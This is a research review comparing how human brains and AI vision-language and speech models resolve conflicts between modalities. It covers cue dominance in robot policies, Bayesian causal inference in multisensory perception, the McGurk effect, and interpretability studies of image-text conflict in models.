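OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction almost perfectly when it needed the instruction to identify the task, but ignored it when the layout of the scene was enough. In the Object set, it still fetched the usual object when the instruction named another one in plain view. When instructions in the Goal set were unreadable, the policies carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove. That task was sometimes the right one, so the low scores for unreadable instructions don't reflect leftover understanding.

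The first column shows results from policies each trained on one task set, which might have exaggerated the contrast. But a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all the sets still completed 98% of swapped-in tasks in the Goal set and none in the Object set.

The second policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, still used the instruction. In the Object set, it completed the swapped-in task on 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task on 30%, and neither on 42%. Both cues influenced it enough to interfere with each other. So which cue dominates depends on how the policy was trained as well as on redundancy in the data.

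The evidence so far comes from comparing three task sets that differ in more than redundancy, so Xie and Alanwar tried to create a redundant cue. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every training image. Each of ten colours stood for one task, so the square identified the task just as reliably as the instruction did. They also trained a control policy without the squares.

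The policy did not come to rely even partly on the square, so being useful in the training data was not enough. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction on 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task that the square indicated on only 7% to 8% of episodes, compared with 3% to 6% for the control. Changing or removing the square never made a difference of more than 5 percentage points.

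According to the linear theory, training determines whether a policy needs a cue, but when either of two cues is sufficient, the policy learns the one with a head start. The base model could already use instructions, so the instruction soon removed the errors from which the policy might have learned about the square. In the Object set, the layout had the head start because the vision encoder already represented it.

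The experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, because the square was small and the fine-tuning method restricts how far a model can change. Showing the square from the beginning of training, before the policy can use instructions, would better test the head-start explanation. If the explanation is right, the square should dominate.

### Current reliability or past usefulness?

According to Xie and Alanwar, brains weight a sense by its current reliability, while networks weight a modality by how well it predicted the right answers in training. The claim about brains is largely right for adults judging height or position, since their weights change from one trial to the next. But it doesn't fit young children who rely on touch when sight is more precise, and it doesn't explain the Colavita effect.

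Reading is another exception. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in ink of another and have to name the ink colour. In the original 1935 experiment, they took 110.3 seconds to do this for 100 words, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares. The ink colour did not slow them down when they read the words instead. Children who can't yet read show little interference, so the word's advantage comes from practice. Unlike a model given a misleading caption, adults still mostly give the right answer but take longer.

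A closer animal parallel to the unlearned square comes from conditioning. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then added a light that predicted it equally well. The rats learned little about the light. Psychologists call this blocking. In the standard account, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the strength $V_i$ of each cue changes in proportion to the error that all the cues together still make:

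$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength the outcome can support, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. Once the noise fully predicts the shock, the bracket is zero and the light can't gain strength. The equation has the same form as a training step for a one-layer linear network with squared error. Blocking is therefore more than a general resemblance between the two systems, because the same arrangement of training makes both fail to learn a perfectly good cue.

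Usefulness also affects which sense dominates in conditioning. According to *The Colavita Visual Dominance Effect*, visual signals tend to control behaviour aimed at food in many species, while sounds tend to control the avoidance of danger. Current reliability can't explain the difference, because a light is no less visible when a shock is coming. The animals may have evolved a readiness to form these associations, or they may have learned them earlier.

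In both brains and networks, a sense or modality comes to dominate because it was useful in the past. Adult perception also adjusts quickly to how reliable each cue is at the moment, which VLMs do only in part. This difference matters when the dominant cue fails. A person relying on sight can switch to touch as soon as the picture blurs, because touch was already in use with less weight, whereas a policy that never learned to use instructions can't fall back on them. Xie and Alanwar cite tests in which robot models with 90% success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell to zero when the objects were moved or the task changed, even though a written instruction was available throughout. Neglected language doesn't explain all of that loss, because moving the objects also makes the required movements harder.

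## How does the brain decide whether two signals belong together?

The reliability rule assumes that both cues come from one source, but everyday sights and sounds often have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose someone hears a dog bark straight ahead and sees a cat 25° to the right. Their estimates of location have a standard deviation of 2° by sight and 8° by hearing. The rule gives sight a weight of 64/68, or 0.94, and places both animals 23.5° to the right, close to the cat but far from the dog. The combined variance doesn't depend on the gap between the cues, so the estimate would seem just as precise, with a standard deviation of 1.9°, as if the bark and the cat had been in the same place.

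Forced fusion means combining two signals as if they had one source, whether or not they do. The alternative, causal inference, means estimating how likely the signals are to share a source and combining them more strongly when that probability is higher.

### Two possible causes

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) describes an ideal observer that considers two explanations for each pair of signals. Either one source at position $s$ produced both ($C = 1$), or a visible source at $s_V$ produced one and an unrelated audible source at $s_A$ produced the other ($C = 2$). In both cases the observer gets only noisy readings, $x_V$ and $x_A$, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_A$.

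The observer also has two prior expectations. Sources tend to be near the centre of view, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_P$ around straight ahead, and two signals share a source with probability $p_c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a common source:

$$P(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A) = \frac{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\,p_c}{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\,p_c + p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}2)\,(1 - p_c)}$$

If the observer knew that there was one source, its best estimate would be the reliability-weighted average, with the expectation of a central position as a third cue. If it knew that there were two, it would ignore vision when locating the sound:

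$$\hat{s}_{C=1} = \frac{x_V/\sigma_V^2 + x_A/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_P^2}, \qquad \hat{s}_{A,\,C=2} = \frac{x_A/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_P^2}$$

It doesn't know, so it averages the two estimates according to how probable each explanation is. Writing $P$ for the probability of a common source, the estimate of the sound's position is

$$\hat{s}_A = P\,\hat{s}_{C=1} + (1 - P)\,\hat{s}_{A,\,C=2}$$

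This average minimises the expected squared error. The observer estimates the light's position in the same way, and so can report different positions for the light and the sound. Forced fusion is the special case where $p_c = 1$, and complete segregation of the senses is the case where $p_c = 0$.

### The pull of vision rises, then collapses

Take the standard deviations from the dog and the cat, 2° for vision and 8° for hearing, with a spatial prior of 15° and even odds of a common source. The arithmetic is simplest for an observer that judges the source only by the gap $d$ between the two readings. With one source, only sensory noise can produce a gap, so its variance is $2^2 + 8^2 = 68$. With two sources, the positions themselves also differ, which adds $2 \times 15^2 = 450$ and makes the variance 518. The odds of a common source are then

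$$\frac{P}{1 - P} = \sqrt{\frac{518}{68}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{d^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{68} - \frac{1}{518}\right)\right]$$

The square root is 2.76, which raises the odds of a common source because one source makes small gaps likely, whereas two sources could produce almost any gap. For a gap of 5°, the exponential is 0.85, so the odds of a common source are 2.35 and the probability is 0.70. For a gap of 25°, the exponential is 0.018 and the probability falls to 0.05.

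If the sound alone seems to come from straight ahead (0°), any shift in the estimate is due to vision.

| Gap between light and sound | Probability of a common source | Position if fused | Final estimate of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.70 | 4.6° | 3.2° |
| 10° | 0.59 | 9.3° | 5.5° |
| 15° | 0.40 | 13.9° | 5.5° |
| 20° | 0.18 | 18.5° | 3.3° |
| 25° | 0.05 | 23.1° | 1.1° |

Under forced fusion, the pull of the light would keep growing with the gap, but under causal inference it peaks at just under 6° and then falls sharply. The full model also accounts for where the two readings lie, which changes the numbers a little. With the sound straight ahead, it gives a 0.63 probability of a common cause and a pull of 2.9° for a gap of 5°, and a probability of 0.02 and a pull of 0.5° for a gap of 25°.

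At a gap of 15°, the observer's final estimate is 5.5°, even though the sound is probably near 0° or near 14°. Averaging in this way avoids large errors. An observer could instead commit to the more probable explanation, or choose between the explanations at random in proportion to their probabilities. Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, describe averaging as the strategy that many people seem to use, though not everyone does.

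### How well the model fits people

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 students. On each trial a light, a burst of noise or both appeared for 35 ms at one of five positions, 5° apart. The students pressed one button for the position of the light and another for that of the sound, so the researchers could tell whether they perceived the two in different places.

With four adjustable numbers ($\sigma_V$, $\sigma_A$, $\sigma_P$ and $p_c$), the model explained 97% of the variance in how often people pressed each button across the 25 combinations of light and sound, compared with 56% for forced fusion. Numbers fitted to half of the data explained 96% of the variance in the other half, so the fit was not just a result of the model's flexibility.

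The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it shared a cause with a light. When they reported separate causes, their pointing tended to shift slightly away from the light, whereas earlier models predict only shifts toward it.

Körding and colleagues argue that the apparent repulsion is only a selection effect. If a sound is straight ahead and a light is 5° to the right, noise in hearing sometimes makes the sound seem further right, close to the light, and on those trials people report a single cause. On most of the remaining trials, the sound happened to seem further left, so the average perceived position on those trials is to the left of the true one. The model explained 87% of the variance in these shifts. Two of its parameters were fitted to the same experiment, but the other two came from trials with only one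 sense.

### Estimates in parietal cortex

The model needs several estimates at once. In *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Rohe and Noppeney (2015) used fMRI to test whether the brain computes them. Five people saw a cloud of dots and heard a burst of noise, and located one while ignoring the other. The experiment had 64 conditions, combining four positions for each stimulus, two levels of visual reliability and two tasks.

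Causal inference explained 82.4% of the variance in the five participants' answers, compared with 79.1% for complete segregation and 60.7% for forced fusion. Averaging over the two explanations was the strategy that best described the group, but it was the most likely strategy for only three of the five people.

Rohe and Noppeney used each person's fitted model to calculate four estimates of position for every condition: from vision alone, from hearing alone, after fusion, and after causal inference. They then trained decoders to predict each estimate from the activity pattern in a brain region, and asked which estimate they could decode best.

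- Visual and auditory areas, including the primary ones, chiefly carried the separate estimate for their own sense.
- The posterior part of the intraparietal sulcus chiefly carried the fused estimate.
- The anterior part of the intraparietal sulcus chiefly carried the causal-inference estimate.

This arrangement resembles the steps of the calculation, but the four estimates are correlated, and most regions carried significant information about several of them. No region carried only one. To rank the estimates, Rohe and Noppeney repeatedly resampled their five participants and counted how often each estimate ranked first. That count measures how consistently an estimate leads but not the size of its lead.

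Five people is also a small sample, even though each spent about 18 hours in the scanner. The data support a gradual change along the sulcus better than three separate stages. Kayser and Shams add that fMRI can't reveal how the neurons in these regions encode the estimates.

### The order in time

Two studies from 2019 used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp and can follow brain activity over milliseconds. In *To integrate or not to integrate*, Aller and Noppeney (2019) gave 13 people much the same task as in the fMRI experiment. They decoded a position from the EEG at each moment and compared it with the predictions of several models.

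For the first 100 ms, the position decoded from the EEG followed the light alone. From 100 to about 200 ms, it fitted forced fusion best, whichever stimulus people had to report and however far apart the two were. Causal inference then gradually took over and fitted best at about 350 ms. At about the same time, the relative influence of light and sound on the EEG most closely matched their relative influence on people's answers. The early dominance of vision may reflect the recording method more than the brain's processing, because the map of space in visual cortex makes visual positions easier to decode from EEG.

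In *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception*, Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney (2019) asked 23 people to count flashes or beeps. The EEG mostly reflected the number of flashes alone until about 500 ms after the sequence began, while the causal-inference estimate grew more prominent from 450 ms. The last flash or beep could come as late as 200 ms, so this growth could begin as little as about 250 ms after the final stimulus.

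A study using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, found the same order but different times. *Synchronisation of Neural Oscillations and Cross-modal Influences* (2020) reports that separate estimates appeared at about 100 to 140 ms, fused ones at 180 to 260 ms and causal-inference estimates at about 620 ms. The order therefore seems more dependable than the exact times, and it makes sense because the final estimate can't be complete before its components are available.

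For these studies, the table gives the share of variance in people's answers that each model explained and the fitted prior probability of a common source.

| Study | People | Causal inference | Forced fusion | Segregation | Prior for a common source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohe and Noppeney | 5 | 82% | 61% | 79% | 0.48 |
| Aller and Noppeney | 13 | 86% | 46% | 85% | 0.15 |
| Rohe and colleagues | 23 | 87% | 62% | 85% | 0.42 |

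Forced fusion fails badly, but complete segregation comes within a few percentage points of causal inference in each study, partly because the two models predict nearly the same answers on many trials. When the stimuli are far apart, both models keep the senses separate, and when people report the more precise sense, the other sense hardly affects their answers in either model. The evidence against segregation comes from the remaining trials, where people's answers shift towards the other sense. Formal comparisons that penalise extra parameters still favoured causal inference in all three studies.

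The prior probability of a common source varies between experiments and can also change from moment to moment. In the counting task, people were more inclined to combine flashes and beeps if the numbers of each had been similar on the previous trial, and trials further back had less influence. People were also more inclined to combine them when alpha waves, a brain rhythm of about 10 cycles per second, were weak just before the stimulus. Recent trials did not measurably change the alpha waves, so the two influences seem to be at least partly separate.

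### What attention changes

In all these experiments, people knew in advance which sense they would report. An apparent effect of causal inference could therefore come from attention, which might make the attended sense more precise before the senses are combined. Ferrari and Noppeney (2021), in *Attention controls multisensory perception via two distinct mechanisms*, separated the two explanations. They used one cue to direct attention to one sense and another, 350 ms after the stimulus, to indicate which sense's location to report. On half of the trials, the two cues indicated different senses.

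Researchers measured how much each stimulus influenced people's answers about location, on a scale from 0 (only the sound matters) to 1 (only the image matters). Attending to vision instead of hearing shifted this measure by about 0.05, while being asked for the visual instead of the auditory location shifted it by about 0.54. Forced fusion, in which the brain always combines the two signals, can't easily explain the second effect, because it leaves only one position to report, and a question asked afterwards can't change how precisely someone saw the image.

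The two effects also differed in the brain recordings. Attention to vision increased the influence of the image in visual and posterior parietal cortex, as expected if attention makes vision more reliable before fusion. The later question changed how parietal cortex combined the estimates. These effects help explain why the weights that Rohe and Noppeney measured in 2018 depended on both attention and which sense people had to report.

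### Neurons and recalibration

Evidence from single neurons is much scarcer. In a 2026 review of causal inference and recalibration, Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Fang and colleagues, who used virtual reality to make macaques see their arm in a different place from where they felt it. The monkeys' errors grew with small conflicts and levelled off with larger ones, as expected if they combined the senses less when the conflict was large. The activity of neurons in premotor and parietal cortex varied with the size of the conflict and with how strongly the monkey combined the two signals on a given trial.

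Nobody knows whether any neurons explicitly represent the probability that two signals share a source. Some circuit models compute it, for example by comparing the activity of "congruent" and "opposite" cells like those in MSTd. This would explain what the opposite cells do, since they respond more when cues conflict. Other models produce the same behaviour without representing the probability, because the connections between their neurons make distant cues influence each other less. The recordings so far are compatible with both kinds of model.

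The decision about a common source may also affect what the brain learns. If a light repeatedly appears a little to the right of a sound, people later hear the sound too far to the right even without the light. This is the ventriloquism aftereffect, a form of recalibration. It is typically strongest for small or moderate gaps and levels off or declines for larger ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this is sensible because a persistent gap between light and sound from the same source means that at least one sense is miscalibrated, while a gap between signals from different sources, such as a cat and a dog, gives no reason to recalibrate.

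Recalibration also depends on feedback. In experiments on heading, visual and vestibular estimates shifted in the same direction when people or monkeys received feedback on their answers, and towards each other when they did not. In monkeys, the preferred headings of neurons in the ventral intraparietal area shifted correspondingly.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking causal inference to recalibration is mostly correlational. A learning mechanism that ignores large errors could also explain why the aftereffect declines. They propose keeping the gaps the same while changing how strongly people believe the signals share a source. If that belief controls learning, the aftereffect should change too.

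### The McGurk effect

Position is only one clue that two signals belong together. *Multisensory correlation computations in the human brain* (2022), an MEG study, found that people's judgements of whether a sight and a sound had a common cause depended on how closely the rhythms of the two were correlated. Meaning and familiarity matter too. According to the 2017 review *Assessing the Role of the ‘Unity Assumption’ on Multisensory Integration*, the belief that a face and a voice belong together reliably increases integration for human speech, but not always for clips of music.

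Speech also provides the hardest case for the causal inference model. In 1976 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice saying "ba-ba" onto a face saying "ga-ga", and about 98% of adults reported "da-da". One mouth could not have produced both signals, because the lips close for "ba" and stay open for "ga". An observer good at causal inference should therefore have kept the voice and the face separate.

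Some mismatches between voice and face disrupt the McGurk illusion more than others. The illusion persists when the voice comes from a very different place than the face, according to *Speech Cues Contribute to Audiovisual Spatial Integration* (2011). *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes* (2021) reports that it also persists when a man's voice is paired with a woman's face, or the reverse. But it becomes less likely when the voice and lips are out of sync, as *Perception of incongruent audiovisual English consonants* (2019) notes. Because voice and lips are closely synchronised in the usual McGurk clip, *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation* (2018) treats the illusion as a conflict between cues, with the timing suggesting one talker and the syllables suggesting two.

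Magnotti and Beauchamp (2017) turned this idea into a model in *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*. They place each syllable on a map with one axis for how it sounds and another for how it looks. "Da" lies between "ba" and "ga" on both axes, but it sounds slightly more like "ba" and looks slightly more like "ga". Fusing a heard "ba" with a seen "ga" gives a point that is also closer to "ba" in sound and "ga" in appearance, so it is fairly plausible that a single talker said "da". Fusing a heard "ga" with a seen "ba" gives a point closer to "ga" in sound and "ba" in appearance, where there is no syllable. The model then infers two talkers and relies mainly on the voice.

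When 60 people heard "ba" while seeing a speaker say "ga", they reported "ba" on 57% of trials and "da" on 40%. The model predicted 51% and 49%. When they heard "ga" and saw "ba", they reported "ga" on 96% of trials, and the model predicted 97%. A version of the model with forced fusion, which always combines the two signals, predicted "da" almost every time for the first pair. It also predicted "da" for the second pair, which people hardly ever fuse.

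The success with the reversed pair is impressive, but all of the clips came from one talker. *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers* (Magnotti, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) tested nine clips from eight talkers on 307 people. The weakest clip produced the illusion on 14% of trials and the strongest on 83%. A model with one fixed position for each syllable can't reproduce that range without adjustments for each clip.

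The frequency of the illusion varied even more between people than between clips. Some people never experienced it and others always did, and earlier work found that such differences are stable for a year or more. The illusion occurred 48% of the time on average in the Chinese group and 44% in the American group, and group membership explained only 0.2% of the variance. Several small studies had reported a weaker illusion in Chinese speakers, but Magnotti and colleagues calculate that a study with 15 people per group has only an 18% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points.

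These individual differences make a McGurk score hard to interpret. In the model's terms, someone who rarely experiences the illusion might have a low prior for a common source, hear the "ba" so clearly that the mismatch is obvious, or be bad at reading lips. *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?* (Brown, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence that lipreading matters, because susceptibility was related to how well people could see where in the mouth a talker formed a consonant.

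Researchers disagree about whether the McGurk illusion measures ordinary audiovisual integration. Tiippana (2014), in *What is the McGurk effect?*, holds that the illusion's strength can be used to measure the strength of integration. Some evidence supports a connection. The illusion becomes stronger when noise makes the voice less reliable, as reliability weighting predicts, and temporarily disrupting the superior temporal sulcus makes people less susceptible to it.

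*The McGurk Illusion* (2023) reports that several independent laboratories now doubt that the illusion and the ordinary integration of voice and lip movements share a mechanism. Part of the case for a shared mechanism comes from brain scans that compared syllables whose sound and lip movements conflicted with syllables whose sound and lip movements matched. Any extra activity for the mismatched syllables could reflect the brain dealing with the conflict, which ordinary speech doesn't contain, rather than integration. A better test of ordinary integration is how much seeing the talker's face improves someone's understanding of noisy speech, because there the voice and the lips agree.

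## How do models settle a conflict between modalities?

When an image and a text disagree, a vision-language model usually follows whichever it is more certain about when given each one alone. Zhang and colleagues showed this with pictures and sentences whose difficulty they could adjust separately.

Their main dataset has 400 groups, each with 14 pictures of coloured shapes and three descriptions. The pictures in a group all support one answer, such as yellow for a triangle, and the descriptions all support another, such as blue. In the easiest picture the triangle is large and alone. In the hardest it fills about 5% of the picture among 70 other shapes, most of which overlap it. The easiest description states that the triangle is blue. A harder one says the triangle is the same colour as a pentagon and gives the pentagon's colour, and the hardest compares the triangle to a familiar blue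 thing. None of the other shapes in the picture has the colour in the text, so the picture never supports the text's answer by accident.

### Relative uncertainty

What a designer finds difficult may be easy for a model, so Zhang and colleagues measured each model's own uncertainty. They gave it the question with only the picture, then with only the text, and calculated the entropy of its answer each time:

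$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

The sum runs over all the words the model could produce. Entropy is zero if one word has all the probability, and 0.69 if two words each have half. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the picture's entropy rose from about 0.25 at the easiest level to over 1.5 at the hardest.

They then compared the text's entropy, $H_t$, with the picture's, $H_v$:

$$\Delta H_{rel} = \frac{2\,(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

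This relative uncertainty ranges from −2 to +2 and is negative when the model is more certain of the text. For example, entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the picture give −1.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families. In all six, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as the text became relatively more uncertain, a pattern they call a law. They found the same decline with a second dataset about the shapes and materials of objects, and with four tasks from another benchmark.

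The models differed in where the curve crossed 50%, which Zhang and colleagues call the balance point. It was below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearly easier than the picture before they followed the text half the time. For the LLaVA models it was near or above zero. Models can rank differently by balance point than by a simple count of answers. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of the pictures were easier for it than the texts. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point, so its preference for pictures was stronger once uncertainty is taken into account.

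The law is weak evidence of how models combine the sources. A model would show a steady decline if it added up the evidence, but also if it always followed the more confident source, as long as confidence varied from case to case. Barua and colleagues' comparison of rules is better evidence.

The relative measure also depends only on the ratio of the two entropies, so entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same −1 as 0.2 and 0.6, although the model is almost sure of both answers with the first pair. Zhang and colleagues split the cases by total entropy and found the decline in both halves, with balance points closer to zero in the more uncertain half.

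They describe the balance point as a model's inherent preference, but their appendix shows that it varies considerably between datasets. It seems to depend on both the model and the type of material, as do the weights that Barua and colleagues fitted.

A later version of the work, *Beyond Fixed Biases*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It reports the same trend with other measures of uncertainty. It also reports that fine-tuning a model to prefer one modality didn't generalise when the training examples were easy, with one source dominating. Training on cases near the balance point worked much better.

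### Answers that switch between layers

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to find the leading answer at each layer, and counted how often it switched between the picture's answer and the text's. They called a case ambiguous if its relative uncertainty lay within 0.5 of the model's balance point. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times on average in ambiguous cases and 0.71 times in clear ones. The other models also switched more often in ambiguous cases.

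The control condition replaced the conflicting text with text about another shape, such as a blue triangle when the question was about a red square. LLaVA-1.5-7B then switched only 0.35 times on average, so the presence of a second colour word doesn't explain the switching.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the switches as the model vacillating between the two answers. A simpler possible explanation is that each layer adds an update to the residual stream, and when the two answers have nearly equal scores, a small update is enough to change which one leads. For example, an update that moves the difference by 0.3 towards the picture's answer would reverse a lead of 0.1 for the text's answer, but not a lead of 4. Zhang and colleagues' heatmap of the score differences fits this explanation, because in ambiguous cases the difference stays close to zero through many layers.

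If so, the switches result from balanced evidence and may play no part in producing the answer. An experiment could test this by holding the score difference steady in the middle layers and checking whether the final answer changes. *Beyond Fixed Biases* reports that training on ambiguous cases reduces the switching, but this would happen whether or not the switches affect the answer, because the training also makes one answer win more clearly.

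### The depth at which one answer wins

Models differ in the layer at which one answer takes a lasting lead. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-Conflict, a dataset of images paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in only 9.2% of cases, while Qwen2.5-VL followed it in 80.7%. In a logit-lens analysis, LLaVA settled on an answer in the middle of the network, whereas Qwen's answer flipped sharply in the late layers.

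The same study then intervened on the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that transform the vector at each position separately. Replacing MLP outputs around the layers where the answer settled reversed 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The study concludes that the process is concentrated in Qwen and spread out in LLaVA. It also found these MLPs push towards the text's answer only when there is a conflicting text, so they amplify a preference that begins elsewhere.

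Its other causal result, that visual information enters through the connector, is less informative because the image has no other way into the language model in these designs.

*Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* studied VideoLLaMA 2, a model that takes in video and sound. Its accuracy fell by 32.3% to near chance on conflicting examples. The study identified 21 "conflict-resolution heads" in layers 15 to 18 by switching off attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. The logit lens showed that the model settled on its answer later, at about layer 25.5. The study infers that the model detects the conflict early and then overwrites that information.

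That inference goes further than the evidence. Palacios and colleagues found with probes that an answer can be present several layers before the logit lens reveals it. This limitation also affects Zhang and colleagues' switching counts. Part of the gap in VideoLLaMA 2 may therefore come from turning an existing answer into a word. A head that matters during a conflict may also simply carry information from the sound or video, in which case it would matter without a conflict too.

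Vankadaru and DuTell tested models on pictures that contradict the models' expectations. They ran each model on a clear picture, then replaced its activations with those from a greyscale copy, one band of layers at a time. If this had the same effect as removing the colour from the picture itself, the relevant evidence must have been in that band, at the positions they replaced.

In all eleven models, the evidence moved from the image positions to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. Vankadaru and DuTell then switched off the 20 heads that contributed most to the answer that matched the image. This reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image in seven of the eight architectures, compared with at most 6.5% for random sets of heads from the same layers.

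When the analysis was repeated on pictures that agreed with the model's expectations, the evidence crossed at nearly the same depth, and removing the heads weakened the answer supported by the image by a similar amount. These heads are therefore part of the ordinary route by which a picture affects an answer, and the model doesn't need a separate circuit for conflicts of this kind.

A model's output can also follow one modality while information from the other is still available. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that understanding of sound fell by up to 56% when sound and picture conflicted, and that blocking visual signals in the deeper layers restored it.

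### Pictures against stored knowledge

A picture can conflict with what a model learned in training, rather than with text in the prompt. For example, a model asked the colour of a blue banana may answer "yellow". Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of such cases in *Pixels versus Priors*, with 493 items about colour and 727 about size. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the paper's main finding is that the learned prior dominates in early layers and the image in later ones.

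Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used the dataset to ask why the wrong answer sometimes wins. Either the model never encodes the unusual colour properly, or it encodes the colour and then fails to use it. They tested ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each, they found the depth at which the score for the colour in the picture first stayed above the score for the usual colour. Some of the results on colour were:

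| Model | Average crossover depth | Picture's colour ahead at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% |

An early crossover doesn't guarantee that a model will answer correctly. LLaVA-OneVision crosses over at nearly the same depth as the smaller InternVL2 but answers correctly far more often. In both model families that the table lists in two sizes, the larger model crosses over earlier and follows the picture more.

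To test for a failure of encoding, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's vectors for the blue banana with its vectors for a yellow one. If the model failed because it had barely encoded the blue, the two sets of vectors should have been closer together in failures than in successes, but they weren't. The average distance in successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance in failures, depending on the model. Probes trained to recognise the colour also worked well a tenth of the way through every network, and their confidence was almost the same whichever answer the model gave.

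This is good evidence that the colour is present in the network when the model answers "yellow". The paper's evidence about what happens next is weaker. Across seven models, the success rate correlated strongly (0.85) with the final gap between the two scores, but not with the strength of encoding. However, a model succeeds here when the picture's colour has the higher score at the last layer, so the gap and the success rate summarise the same numbers.

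The causal experiment has a similar problem. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran a model on the blue banana but replaced its vectors partway through with those from the yellow banana, and 60% to 84% of the answers changed from the picture's colour to the usual one. Because those vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, the image tokens now supported "yellow". The change shows that the answer still depended on the image positions at that layer. The researchers attribute it to the mechanism that chooses between picture and prior, but the experiment doesn't show a prior overriding the picture.

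Replacing only the vector at the last position changed almost nothing, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that this technique fails for vision-language models. Vankadaru and DuTell's results suggest that whether it works depends on the layer. In their experiments, the answer position had no effect in early layers but accounted for most of the effect in late ones, because the evidence had reached that position by then.

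The two groups that used the 2025 dataset also disagree about Qwen2-VL. Golovanevsky and colleagues reported a perceptual "blind spot" in it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replied that it ranks fifth of seven models by the distance between its vectors for the two bananas. Those distances vary 47-fold between models and depend on the scale of each model's vectors, so the ranking means little. The probe results are a better reply, since the probes recovered the colour from Qwen2-VL as well as from the others.

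If the picture's evidence is already in the network, improving the picture shouldn't help much. Vankadaru and DuTell sharpened the surprising object or raised its contrast, and neither change made any of the nine models follow the picture more often. On heavily blurred pictures, however, restoring only that object raised the share of picture-following answers by 10 to 35 percentage points. Interventions inside the network had some success with clear pictures. Tripling the contribution of the 20 heads switched 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior to the picture's answer, though it worked less well on a second dataset. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues gained at most 3.4 percentage points by adding a fixed direction to the vectors in early layers, and at most 3.8 by adjusting selected features of those vectors.

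In five of six models that Xie and Alanwar tested on recoloured photographs, such as the purple banana, naming the object had a larger effect when the colour was faint. It lowered the probability of the colour shown by 6% to 12%, in relative terms, when the colour was vivid, and by 10% to 36% when they had removed most of the colour. Whether a Bayesian observer would shift in the same way is unknown. Xie and Alanwar calculated a Bayesian prediction but dropped it because it was wrong by up to 0.32 even for objects with no typical colour, where expectations should make no difference.

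### A McGurk test for a speech model

Speech allows a more direct comparison between models and people because both can be given the same clips. Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, tested AV-HuBERT, a speech-recognition model that uses sound and video of the speaker's mouth. In 25 clips, he dubbed a spoken "ba" onto a mouth saying "ga", a combination that often makes people hear "da". Forty-four Spanish speakers each judged one clip.

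| Answer | AV-HuBERT (25 clips) | People (44) |
|---|---|---|
| "ba", the sound | 8 (32.0%) | 14 (31.8%) |
| "da", the fusion | 17 (68.0%) | 21 (47.7%) |
| "ga", the mouth | 0 | 6 (13.6%) |
| "pa" | 0 | 3 (6.8%) |

When the mouth also said "ba", the model answered "ba" for 24 of 25 clips, so it doesn't simply favour "da". Portillo López concludes that the model matches the human threshold for resisting the visual signal, because its rate of "ba" is nearly identical to that of humans, but that it fuses the two signals too readily.

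A match on one rate shows very little, especially with samples this small. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of "ba" is about 17% to 52% for the model and about 20% to 47% for people. One more "ba" from the model would have moved its rate to 36%. The difference in fusion rates is also uncertain, with an interval from about −3 to +44 percentage points.

The model's excess of fused answers ("da") reflects the same difference as its lack of "ga" and "pa" answers. The rates of "ba" match, so the remaining answers add up to about 68% in both groups. The model's were all "da", while people's included nine that were "ga" or "pa". That people gave these answers and the model didn't is the best-supported difference in the data. If both were equally likely to give them, all nine would come from people only about one time in 80.

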